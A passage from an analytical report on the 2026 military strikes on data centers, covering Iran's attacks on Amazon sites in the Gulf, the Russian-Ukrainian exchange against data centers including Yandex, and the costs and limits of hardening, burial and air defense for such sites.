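AWS also confirmed damage at a site in Bahrain but attributed it to a strike nearby. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that Iran had targeted the site deliberately, to identify how such centers supported enemy forces. AWS declined to comment on that claim (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The British defense institute RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the two Emirati sites on purpose, but highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used them (*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*).

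There is no public evidence that the strikes hurt either military. American rules require cloud companies to keep government and military data in the United States or on American bases unless they have special authorization. Legal researchers cited in NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* knew of no such authorization for Amazon's Gulf sites. The strikes did disrupt civilian life, as banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region.

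Over the next month Iran widened its threats. The Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Faye Simanjuntak of the Asia Society reports that on March 31 the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps threatened 18 American companies in the Gulf and accused them of helping American intelligence. G42 was the only non-American company that Iran named, according to Foreign Policy.

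Later attacks are less certain. The *Financial Times* reported that another Iranian drone hit an Amazon data center in Bahrain on April 1. Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai the next day, but NDTV's report of the claim cites no other source. On March 11, a missile, apparently American or Israeli, also reportedly struck a data center in Tehran belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah.

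In April Iran's armed forces also released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters. They did not indicate that Iran had attacked the campus.

### The aftermath and the renewed threats

A ceasefire halted the main fighting in April, though the United States kept up a naval blockade of Iran. According to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*, the two governments reached a 14-point agreement in June, but it soon broke down, and American forces have since carried out periodic strikes that Washington calls limited or defensive.

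Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted on September 11, more than six months after the first strikes. A few days later, AWS disclosed that it could not recover some customer data in the UAE and Bahrain (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). An AI developer that kept copies of its models elsewhere would avoid this kind of loss, but some of Amazon's customers had less freedom to do so. According to Responsible Statecraft, when cloud companies advised clients to move their data abroad, governments could not move certain public-sector data because Gulf laws required it to stay within national borders.

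In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former Revolutionary Guard commander who is now secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that data centers and AI facilities across the region could become targets if the war resumed. *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, also listed undersea cables as possible targets. In a CNN interview published on November 29, Rezaei threatened the data centers that American companies are building in the region and predicted an American crisis worse than that of 1929. "The heart of the US economy is now right under our feet," he said. IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* notes that he did not name any facility on American soil.

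Rezaei's prediction is not credible. According to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, about six analysts consulted by CNN expected widespread and sustained attacks to seriously harm Gulf economies but not the American one. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* points out that Rezaei offered no evidence and that about half the world's data-center market should be in the United States by 2030. Bad news from the Gulf could still lower technology share prices, a more modest version of the same threat.

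### The redesign of the UAE campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. In September, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising the 5-gigawatt project. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were also considering adding air defenses, putting some buildings underground and housing the most sensitive data inside mountains.

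G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review to meet security standards. This does not contradict the Reuters report, whose sources expected the first phase to continue at its present site with some added protection and only the later phases to move. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a new master plan or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

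The benefit of dispersal would depend heavily on air defense. Suppose each drone has a 5 percent chance of getting through, roughly the rate Soliman reports for the war up to early May, and one hit disables a site. A hundred drones aimed at one campus would almost certainly disable it. If the UAE spread the same capacity over ten sites and Iran aimed ten drones at each, Iran would disable about four sites on average. If the UAE had no air defenses, Iran could disable all ten, and dispersal would help very little.

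According to The National, spreading a data center across several sites means that each site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, and splitting a large group of chips can slow down training. Slower training may matter less for this campus, because much of it may serve users instead of training models. Al Otaiba has said that the campus could serve roughly half the world's population.

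A state that starts to disperse its exposed data centers can provoke an early attack, but this danger seems smaller in the UAE than in a contest between the United States and China. Iran threatens the campus to discourage a renewed American war, not to win an AI race. If it attacked now, before dispersal weakened that threat, it would probably bring on the war it wants to prevent.

### Why retaliation in kind deters Iran so weakly

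In the earlier example, a striker as dispersed as country B lost 14 units of compute to retaliation in kind and 6 in other ways, so an attack had to disable more than 40 percent of the victim's compute for the striker to gain more than it lost. If the striker's entire stock of compute were worth only 2 units, it would lose at most 8 in total, and the break-even point would fall to 16 percent. The same reasoning applies to Iran, although it would gain from economic pain and political pressure rather than from delaying American AI.

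The reported strike on the Bank Sepah site in Tehran fits this pattern. Nothing suggests that the site was important to AI, or that whoever hit it was retaliating for the attacks on Amazon. If the strike was retaliation, it did not deter Iran for long, since Iran reportedly struck Amazon in Bahrain again three weeks later.

The United States can threaten Iran with much worse than the loss of data centers. Trump has threatened Iran's power plants, though Soliman thinks Iran would almost certainly respond by attacking the Gulf's energy supply. In March such threats could do little to deter Iran, because American and Israeli aircraft were already bombing the country and had killed its leader. Threatening to punish a state deters it only if it expects to avoid punishment by holding back. The ceasefire gave Iran more to lose, and the known attacks on Gulf data centers all date from March and April.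 This timing is consistent with deterrence, but Iran may instead have had less reason to attack once the main fighting stopped.

Iran attacked ordinary cloud services and threatened unfinished AI campuses because American companies owned them or had a stake in them, not because it wanted to stop a dangerous AI project. The United States could not have satisfied Iran by agreeing to train less powerful models, so MAIM is of little help in understanding such an enemy.

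The share of American AI computing that Iran could threaten in the UAE depends on how much of the planned capacity is built. If Stargate UAE used power as efficiently as Colossus 2, its full gigawatt would have the computing capacity of about 1.2 million H100s, or about 4 percent of the compute that the United States should have at the end of 2026. Losing it for two years would remove the equivalent of 0.9 months of national computing, compared with 1.2 months for Colossus 2. The first 200 megawatts would amount to less than 1 percent of the American total at the end of 2026. The full 5-gigawatt campus would equal about 19 percent of that total, but a smaller share of the American total by the time the campus was finished.

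Iran therefore could not stop American AI by attacking data centers in the Gulf, even if all those now planned were running. Losing one campus could still badly disrupt a company that relied on it, and Iran could disable a campus in the Gulf much more easily than a similar one in Texas.

The Gulf states would suffer most from attacks on the data centers, since they supply much of the capital and have staked their post-oil economic plans on the projects. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes Iran's strategy as countering military power with economic pain. Iran also targeted refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions. Attacking data centers is one more way for Iran to make its neighbors press Washington for restraint.

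Valuable American data centers in the Gulf could also push Washington the other way, because they would strengthen the case for bombing Iranian launchers and drone stocks at the start of a new war. Iran's commanders would know this and might fire early.

### Commitment or liability

Some Gulf leaders hoped that American compute would bring American protection. *For the Gulf States, Investment in AI Is Partly About U.S. Protection* (2026), published five days before the war began, gives this as one motive for the spending. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) compares the strategic importance of racks of processors to that of military bases in the past. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggests that compute could make the Gulf more important to American foreign policy, as oil reserves once did.

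American AI data centers give the Gulf states a silicon shield, but a weaker one than Taiwan's. The United States would need years to replace Taiwan's chip factories, but it can build data centers at home and in many allied countries. If the Gulf data centers became too dangerous to run, American companies could send their next chips elsewhere, leaving the Gulf states with the buildings and power plants.

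During the war, the United States showed little sign of a special commitment to defending data centers. According to another essay in Foreign Affairs, it moved troops and equipment out of Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE before the war because it expected Iran to attack bases there, and its commanders ran the campaign from American soil. The AI agreements with the UAE had dealt with supply chains and political alignment. Ali Bakir of Qatar University, quoted in Scroll.in, says they appear to have been made without considering physical defense in a major war. The war was only a partial test, because the largest campuses were still under construction. Washington might work harder to defend a campus that trained the best American models.

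An American AI data center in the Gulf, like the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, can reassure an ally while giving an enemy an easier target. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that Gulf governments are asking whether alignment with Washington caused the threat it was supposed to prevent. Responsible Statecraft notes that Iran spared Chinese data centers in the region. That suggests ownership mattered, though RUSI describes the Chinese presence as smaller, so there was less to hit. The Emirati company Khazna says all its existing data centers kept operating throughout the war.

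American data centers did not bring the war to the Gulf, however, because Iran was already attacking countries that hosted American forces. The data centers seem to have given Iran extra targets without giving it another reason to fight. The four drones that reportedly struck them were a small share of the drones that hit civilian targets, including airports and hotels. NDTV's article suggests that Iran may have hit the data centers partly because they were large, fragile and lacked air defenses of their own.

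Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, argues that the strikes failed in their aim, which he believes was to make investors doubt that the Gulf was stable enough for such large projects. He says the region's capital, energy and location are as attractive as before, and that state investors who plan for decades do not leave because a few drones get through. He compares the Gulf with Taiwan, whose chip industry grew under constant threat of invasion. He made the same case in July in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (2026), against those who wanted to move AI work out of the region.

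Some companies have reaffirmed their plans for AI in the Gulf. Brookfield, a large investment company, confirmed a $20 billion data-center partnership with Qatar's state fund. G42 said its conviction had "only deepened," according to The Next Web. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that on November 2 OpenAI announced a partnership with G42 and Abu Dhabi's state oil company. But that deal covers the use of AI in the oil business and does not commit OpenAI to more data centers within Iran's range.

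Continued work on Stargate UAE is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the partners had bought much of the equipment before the war. A better test will be whether they pay for the other four gigawatts. The reported redesign suggests that Iran has changed how the UAE plans to build, even if it has not stopped construction. Soliman recommends much the same changes, including spreading capacity over several sites, so his claim that the strikes failed is best read as a claim about investment rather than plans or costs.

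*Silicon Valley's Bad Bet on the Gulf* (Bartnick, 2026), published in *Foreign Affairs* in June, makes the opposing case, calling the AI build-out there "doomed from the start." Other critics had given similar warnings before the war. In June 2025 Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, objected to building America's largest data centers within easy reach of Iran and its allies, according to Parkiet's *Iran burzy amerykańskie marzenia o AI w Zatoce Perskiej* (2025). The White House answered that Trump was fully committed to the deals. Two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and Jeanne Shaheen, had warned that the United States could come to depend on the Middle East for AI as it does on Taiwan for chips.

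Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue in *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals* that the war destroyed the economic case for the original deal, and that the Trump administration then gave away its leverage over the UAE to make up for the damage. If they are right, the campuses are already a liability even without another attack, because Washington has to offer its partners more to keep them content.

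Insurance could limit the building of American data centers in the Gulf before strategic concerns do. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy, according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026). He exaggerated, since one drone would be unlikely to destroy a whole campus and Iran had to launch about 20 for every one that hit anything. But at his price 20 drones would cost $100,000, and even at ten times that price they would cost far less than the damage they could do.

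Pottinger proposed that American companies building in the region pay $3 billion a year toward its defense. Spread over the 8 to 10 gigawatts now planned, that would be $300 million to $375 million per gigawatt a year, or about 1 percent of the construction cost. Companies could probably afford this if it bought enough protection. But Pottinger based that figure on the $6 billion the United States had spent over two years fighting Iran's allies in the region, and a direct war with Iran costs far more.

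American cloud companies have mostly kept quiet, and Soliman reports that some are waiting to see how the war ends. Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*, which summarizes a later Responsible Statecraft analysis, says that higher insurance and security costs could lead companies to consider Singapore or India instead. It quotes Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs, who expects the Gulf to find it harder to become a global technology center but thinks it could still become the leading one in its region.

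## The Russian and Ukrainian strikes on data centers in 2026

Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centers in September 2026, and Ukraine responded by striking Russian data centers about two weeks later. Ukrainian drones could reach most of Russia's data centers, so Russia had much more compute at risk than Iran, which had little to lose when it attacked Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. The exchange is the best evidence so far of how two countries behave when each can hit the other's data centers.

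### Russia's September campaign

Russian attacks had already damaged Ukrainian telecommunications, including an important data center in Kyiv on July 2, but they became systematic on September 23, when Russian drones hit several data centers in the capital. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target*, Russia's Defense Ministry claimed responsibility for two of the strikes and said the sites served Ukraine's military and security agencies, but Ukraine's foreign minister denied that they did.

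About 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had trouble getting online. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* that the internet provider Utels restored service to most of its customers within about two hours, while nearly half of another provider's network temporarily failed. The hosting company MiroHost lost its entire Kyiv data center. Stokel-Walker (2026), writing in *Scientific American*, dates that loss to September 23, but The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations* dates it to September 24.

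On September 25 and 26, Russia twice hit a Cosmonova data center, interrupting several television channels. Two strikes on a Kyiv data center on September 27 injured three people, two of them children, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children* (2026). The same day, Russia's Defense Ministry posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox," according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). By October 8, Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers of at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026).

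### Ukraine's retaliation

Ukraine mainly targeted Yandex, a Russian company that runs a search engine, a taxi service, a payment system and a large cloud business. On the night of October 7–8, drones started a fire at its data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. Ukraine hit Yandex's Kaluga site on October 9 and its Vladimir site on October 11. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Sasovo and Vladimir sites shut down completely and that Kaluga lost part of its equipment. President Zelensky told reporters that Ukraine always responds in kind.

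On October 14 Ukrainian drones struck a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in Balakovo. On October 18 they hit one near St. Petersburg that belongs to the social media company VK. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) also reports a strike on a facility linked to the Federal Tax Service. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, in *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026), reports that six out of twelve Yandex, Sberbank and VK sites were hit in October, while most reports name five.

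Ukraine had not previously bombed data centers as part of its strategy, according to *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026). It had apparently attacked at least one by hacking. In April 2024, hackers linked to Ukraine's security service reportedly destroyed more than 300 terabytes of data at a Russian cloud company that served military contractors, according to Verkkouutiset's *Ukrainan hakkerit tuhosivat Venäjän suuren datakeskuksen*.

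Russia continued its own strikes. In November its Defense Ministry claimed to have hit the server rooms of the company MKM Telecom, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine*. On December 2 Russian drones struck a data center in Dnipro. The extent of the damage was not yet known to the Russian outlet CNews when it published *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026).

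### Why Russia was more exposed

Russia can reach every data center in Ukraine, while Ukraine has to get its drones through Russian air defenses. In the formula for exposure, the chance that an attack disables a given site is therefore probably higher for Ukrainian sites. But Russia keeps a much larger share of its capacity at each large site than Ukraine does.

Yandex lost the use of much of three of its six Russian data centers in four days. Serhiy Petrenko, who once ran Yandex's Ukrainian business, estimates that about 80 percent of Russian data centers are in or around Moscow, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026). According to an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express, *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, Yandex had practiced for the loss of one site, but not three. Amazon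 had the same problem in the UAE, where Iran hit two of its three zones at once.

Russian companies had known about the danger for years. In July 2023, after drone attacks on Moscow, many were already trying to move their data beyond the Ural Mountains. The hosting company RUVDS said its number of customers in cities such as Yekaterinburg and Novosibirsk had grown by more than 80 percent in a year, compared with 17 percent in European Russia, according to Lrytas' *Dėl ukrainiečių atakų rusų duomenų centrų klientai bėga už Uralo* (2023). But commercial data centers beyond the Urals had almost no free space.

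Moving data abroad was harder still, because Russia requires companies to store it in Russia. Ukraine had similar restrictions on some data until its parliament relaxed them a week before the 2022 invasion. Ukraine has since stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, which Russia cannot bomb without attacking NATO members.

Capacity abroad helped MiroHost limit the disruption. The company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, and the destruction of its Kyiv site affected only about one customer in twenty, Stokel-Walker reports. The clients of Parkovyi, a Kyiv data center that Russian strikes permanently shut down, also had their data running at backup sites in the European Union, according to UNN's *The "Parkovyi" data center in Kyiv has completely ceased operations* (2026).

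This protection is expensive. MiroHost's president, Oleksandr Olshansky, says his company in effect doubled its available computing capacity to prepare for an attack. Many Ukrainian providers could not afford that. After CityHost lost equipment in Kyiv, it hurriedly set up backups abroad and could not tell customers when its services would return, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* (2026).

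Ukraine also has many small internet providers, so losing any one of them has little effect nationally. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, thinks Russia would have to strike about a hundred sites continuously to knock the country offline.

### Outages and recovery

Ukraine hit fewer data centers than Russia did but caused much wider disruption. Russians had trouble paying for goods, ordering taxis and reaching the websites of banks, retailers and the national railway, and courts postponed hearings. The outages spread to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, where Yandex users could not order taxis or food, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). About 64,000 customers used Yandex's cloud in mid-2026, though the company has not disclosed how many the strikes affected.

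Yandex restored its main cloud services by October 23 and returned to normal operation on November 19, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков*. Engineers set up a new cloud zone in 13 days, which usually takes months, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). They recovered 97.16 percent of cloud customers' data. The rest cannot be recovered because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

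Repairing the sites will take much longer than restoring services did. *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (The Moscow Times, 2026) cites a Kommersant estimate that full repairs could take up to six months. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet-freedom activist, doubts that even a year would be enough, because sanctions and a worldwide shortage make advanced chips hard to obtain.

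The facilities hit in October accounted for roughly 11 percent of Russia's data-center capacity. Losing all of that capacity for six months would be equivalent to losing the country's entire capacity for about three weeks. The real loss should be smaller, because Kaluga was only partly disabled and some equipment could return to service sooner. By this measure the attack was modest, yet it disrupted much of Russian daily life for days. The measure does not reflect how many people depend on a particular company.

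The most widely repeated claim about the strikes was that they had crippled Russia's online propaganda. Meduza reported that cybersecurity experts had put Russian bot traffic at 49 percent of its usual level, and Zelensky said there was less hatred on social media as a result. LB.ua reports that the Ukrainian research group CAT-UA also recorded less activity by networks of fake accounts that spread messages against mobilization. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that others soon disputed the claim. "Bot traffic" can include any automated requests, such as a search engine's requests to index web pages, so a fall after an attack on Russia's largest search company would not by itself show that propaganda had declined.

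### The effect on Russian AI

Yandex trains its AI models on three supercomputers, all at data centers that Ukraine hit. The Sasovo data center housed Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, and the Vladimir data center housed Galushkin. Sasovo held about 71 percent of their combined computing power, based on the speeds given in TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026).

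Early reports assumed heavy losses. Klimarev said the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race," reasoning that fire and soot must have ruined the electronics. But on October 26 Yandex announced that all three supercomputers had survived and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has an obvious interest in playing down its losses, but if its account is true, Russia lost the use of the machines for a time and does not have to replace chips that it cannot easily buy.

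Little can be learned from the strikes about an attack on a leading AI project. Judging by their speeds, the three supercomputers contain roughly 3,600 Nvidia A100 chips, an older model. That is a little over 1,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, and Colossus 2 has more than a thousand times as much. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a Russian university with ties to the Kremlin estimates that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China in AI. Nobody had reason to fear that Yandex was about to build a superintelligence, and most people noticed the strikes because a payment or a taxi order failed.

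### Did retaliation in kind restrain Russia?

Russia attacked first even though it was more exposed, and so had more to lose from an exchange, and Ukraine's foreign backups limited what an attack could achieve. By contrast, the strike conditions suggest that the less exposed side should be more tempted to attack first.

Tetiana Trach, a Russia researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, thinks Moscow was looking for new ways to put pressure on Ukraine after Russian offensives had failed. Even short outages could serve that purpose. Russia was not trying to delay Ukrainian AI, so its attack was neither preventive nor preemptive. Ukraine's low exposure reduced the harm but did not deter the attack.

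Russian leaders may also have misjudged their own exposure. Bendett told The Kyiv Independent that the Russians "didn't think it would get that far, that fast." They may have trusted their air defenses. It was not immediately clear why these failed near the Yandex sites, but Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, says Russia has too few of them for so large a country. Because a state is deterred only by dangers it recognizes, an attacker that underestimates its exposure may act as if it had little.

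The war made retaliation in kind a weaker threat. Ukraine was already using long-range drones against Russian oil refineries and warehouses, and any drone it sent to a data center could not hit another target. In the earlier example, a striker as concentrated as country A lost compute worth about 34 to retaliation. If the same weapons would otherwise have destroyed refineries worth 30, the striker would lose only 4 more by attacking data centers. For two countries at peace, the whole loss from retaliation would be additional, so the threat might restrain the United States and China more than it restrained Russia.

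There is some evidence that Russia and Ukraine had earlier held back from striking data centers. A pro-war Russian blogger known as Art Jockey wrote that both countries had treated them as an informal red line until Putin crossed it. His account fits the fact that neither side had bombed data centers systematically for more than four years. But he is one commentator, and a Russian attack had already damaged a major data center in July. Both sides may simply have preferred other targets, or Ukraine may have had too few long-range drones to spare.

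Retaliation did not end the Russian campaign either, since Russia kept attacking in November and December. The published lists name far fewer Russian strikes on data centers for those two months than for late September. Ukraine's response may have had some effect, but Russia may also have run short of worthwhile targets, and the lists are probably incomplete because they draw largely on announcements by Russia's own ministry. In Trach's view, Russia "appears willing to accept this risk."

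Unequal exposure affected which side suffered more once the exchange began. Reiners called Yandex "an excellent target" because so much of Russian life depends on a few of the company's buildings. Ukraine had little reason to hold back, since Russia was already striking Ukrainian data centers and few large ones were left for it to threaten.

### What each side changed afterward

On September 25, two days after the campaign began, Ukraine decided to protect its data centers better. Prime Minister Serhiy Koretskyi said the country had to plan for the worst case, though its companies had already taken the most useful precaution by storing data abroad.

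Russia had more to change than Ukraine. Its digital ministry began talks with the Defense Ministry on protecting data centers, and the governor of Kemerovo, a coal-mining region in Siberia, proposed putting them in disused open-pit mines. Yandex is spreading its cloud over new independent sites in several regions, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Російський "Яндекс" безповоротно втратив дані 3% клієнтів після атак дронів*. It has not disclosed the location of one of its new zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. The company now turns on backups by default for new virtual machines, and its taxi drivers can receive orders by phone call and text message if the app fails.

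Yandex also changed its contracts on October 10, between the second and third strikes on its sites, to exclude liability for failures caused by drone attacks. Customers who want protection against another strike may therefore have to pay for their own backups.

Russia has little spare computing capacity for sale. Nearly 90 percent of the country's cloud resources are already in use, according to Kommersant's sources, and Moscow reportedly has only about 50 megawatts of unused data-center capacity. Putin has ordered private operators to reserve 10 percent of their capacity for emergencies, and the government can claim it at 24 hours' notice. The order adds no new machines, so ordinary customers could lose computing capacity whenever the government claims its share.

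Some Russian companies have started looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, and Kommersant's sources say a few have already moved work abroad. Klimarev expects many more to follow and the authorities to relax internet controls. If he is right, getting the kind of protection Ukraine already had will require Russia to give up part of the digital isolation it has spent years building.

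## Hardening and air defense of data centers

On October 21, 2026, two weeks after the first Ukrainian strike on Yandex, Russia's digital ministry circulated guidance on protecting data centers from drones. It recommends nets, camouflage and jamming equipment for existing sites. For new sites, it also recommends shielding server halls, cooling and power supplies from shock waves and shrapnel, according to Cybernews' *Russia desperate to camouflage its data centers*.

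In TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (2026), the Russian investor Roman Chustuzian says such protection might add 5 to 10 percent to the cost of a site, while an attack could destroy 87 percent of its value. On those figures, protection pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a loss by about 6 to 12 percentage points. A Russian owner might well expect a reduction that large, but an owner in Ohio probably would not.

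Hardening lowers p, the chance that an attack disables a site, in the formula for exposure. Air defense stops weapons before they arrive, and protective construction limits the damage from those that get through.

### Construction that limits damage

Most of the industry's security standards are meant to keep intruders out, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stokel-Walker. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) lists blast-proof windows, doors that resist forced entry, and vehicle barriers among the usual measures. Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk* puts the cost of fences, gatehouses and barriers at $5 million to $20 million even at smaller sites, and the cost of advanced security at up to 5 percent of construction costs. For a one-gigawatt campus, 5 percent would be about $600 million at Forbes' figure of $12 million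 per megawatt for land, buildings and power. These measures work against burglars and car bombs but do little against an air attack.

Operators can protect generators and ventilation units from drones with screens and nets. Autonomy Global's *Drone Threat to Data Centers* also recommends stretching cables over rooftop cooling equipment, which American owners can do without a regulator's approval. These barriers may stop a small drone or make it explode before it reaches the equipment. They do much less against a Shahed, whose warhead weighs about 50 kilograms, and almost nothing against a ballistic missile. CNN reports that Iran hit an Amazon data center in Bahrain with a missile on July 21, so attacks on Gulf data centers did not end with the April ceasefire.

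Hardening can probably limit the damage from attacks that score only a few hits, although Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that there was little anyone could do to harden data centers against bombs and drones. Strong walls between halls can confine a fire. Spare chillers, pumps and transformers, placed well apart, can keep a building running after one fails. But the owner has to pay for equipment that normally stands idle, and an attacker who keeps firing will eventually destroy the spares too.

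### Burial

Burying a data center protects its chips from drones and most missiles. Larry Hall, who sells converted bunkers in Kansas, told Jones that an underground data center built to withstand a nuclear attack costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice as much as one above ground. He thought it would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years for an ordinary one.

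The extra building cost would be affordable for the largest projects. The Stargate site in Abilene has about four million square feet of buildings, so burying them at Hall's price would add about $4 billion to the $32 billion that Epoch AI expects the campus to cost. But Hall's price excludes power and cooling, which are harder to put underground than chips.

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a one-gigawatt campus must remove a gigawatt of heat continuously. Rock conducts heat slowly, so the rock around a buried campus would soon become too warm to absorb much more. If the site used air that warmed by 15 degrees Celsius, fans would have to move about 55,000 cubic meters of it every second. Water carries heat much better, but if it warmed by 10 degrees, the site would still need 24 cubic meters a second, the flow of a small river. Some of the cooling system must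 therefore reach the surface or a large body of water, where it is easier to damage than the buried chips.

A buried site could rely on stored cold water for a short time. If the water could warm by 20 degrees, absorbing an hour's heat would take about 43,000 cubic meters, or 17 Olympic swimming pools, and a day's heat would take more than 400 pools. This might keep the site running through a brief raid, but not through weeks of attacks. The site would also need power from the surface, since underground generators require fuel, fresh air and a way to release their exhaust.

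Existing underground data centers are far smaller than a gigawatt. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway, which houses the national supercomputer Olivia, occupies a former mine and draws its cooling water from the fjord beside it. The Swedish internet company Bahnhof runs a data center in a Cold War shelter under Stockholm, and China's Tencent has put servers in mountain tunnels in Guizhou province. SubTropolis, a limestone mine beneath Kansas City that also contains data centers, has more floor space than all the buildings at Abilene combined, so finding room underground for a gigawatt of chips is easier than powering and cooling them there.

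Delay could be the most serious drawback of burying a data center for a company in a race. If recent growth continued, the computing capacity of the largest rival site would more than triple during a one-year delay.

Burying a data center does not guarantee its safety either. In June 2025 the United States dropped twelve of its heaviest conventional bombs on Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain. Iran has no comparable weapon, so burial would be more useful for data centers in the United Arab Emirates, where officials are considering it. Burial would also protect an American campus from China better than a Chinese campus from the United States.

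### Detecting and stopping drones

Operators can use radar, cameras and radio sensors to detect approaching drones, though radio sensors miss drones that send no signals. Forbes puts the price of counter-drone systems between a couple of hundred thousand dollars and the low millions, depending on the site. A Shahed flies at roughly 185 kilometers an hour, so a radar that detected one ten kilometers away would give a little over three minutes' warning. Staff could take shelter and start the generators in that time, but they could not move the chips.

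Jamming drowns out a drone's radio link to its pilot or the satellite signals it navigates by. It costs little to use and can affect many drones at once, but it fails against a drone that follows stored instructions or receives them through an optical fiber. Markwayne Mullin, the US secretary of homeland security, told Congress in June that his department could bring down fiber-guided drones only by physical force, according to IANS's *US seeks new powers to stop drone threats* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) points out that jamming can also disrupt the radar, communications and GPS of passing airliners.

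Guns, lasers and small interceptor drones can destroy an attacking drone at short range. A laser uses only electricity, but it must stay on its target for several seconds and loses strength in fog, rain or dust. High-power microwaves can disable the electronics of several drones at once. All of these are poorly suited to stopping ballistic missiles, which arrive at several times the speed of sound and require interceptor missiles such as the American Patriot. A Patriot battery with its missiles costs about $1 billion, or about 3 percent of the cost of the Abilene campus.

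### Why a high interception rate may not be enough

If 100 drones attack a site and the defenses have a 95 percent chance of stopping each one, five will get through on average. The chance of stopping all 100 is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6 percent.

| Chance of stopping each drone | Average number of 100 that get through | Chance that none of 10 gets through | Chance that none of 100 gets through |
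|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 90% | 37% |

To have an even chance of stopping all 100 drones, the defenses would have to stop each one with 99.3 percent probability. A defender can raise the interception rate by combining layers of defense. If jamming stops 80 percent of the drones and guns stop 75 percent of the rest, the two together stop 95 percent. But if none of the drones respond to jamming, the guns alone stop only 75 percent. The calculation assumes that each interception is independent, but in a large raid the rate could fall sharply once the defenders ran out of loaded weapons or had more targets than they could track.

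Protective construction improves a site's chance of surviving an attack even if the interception rate stays the same. If defenses intercept 95 percent of 100 drones, and only one in five of those that get through disables the site, each drone has a 1 percent chance of disabling it and the site has a 37 percent chance of staying in operation. That is the same improvement as raising the interception rate from 95 to 99 percent.

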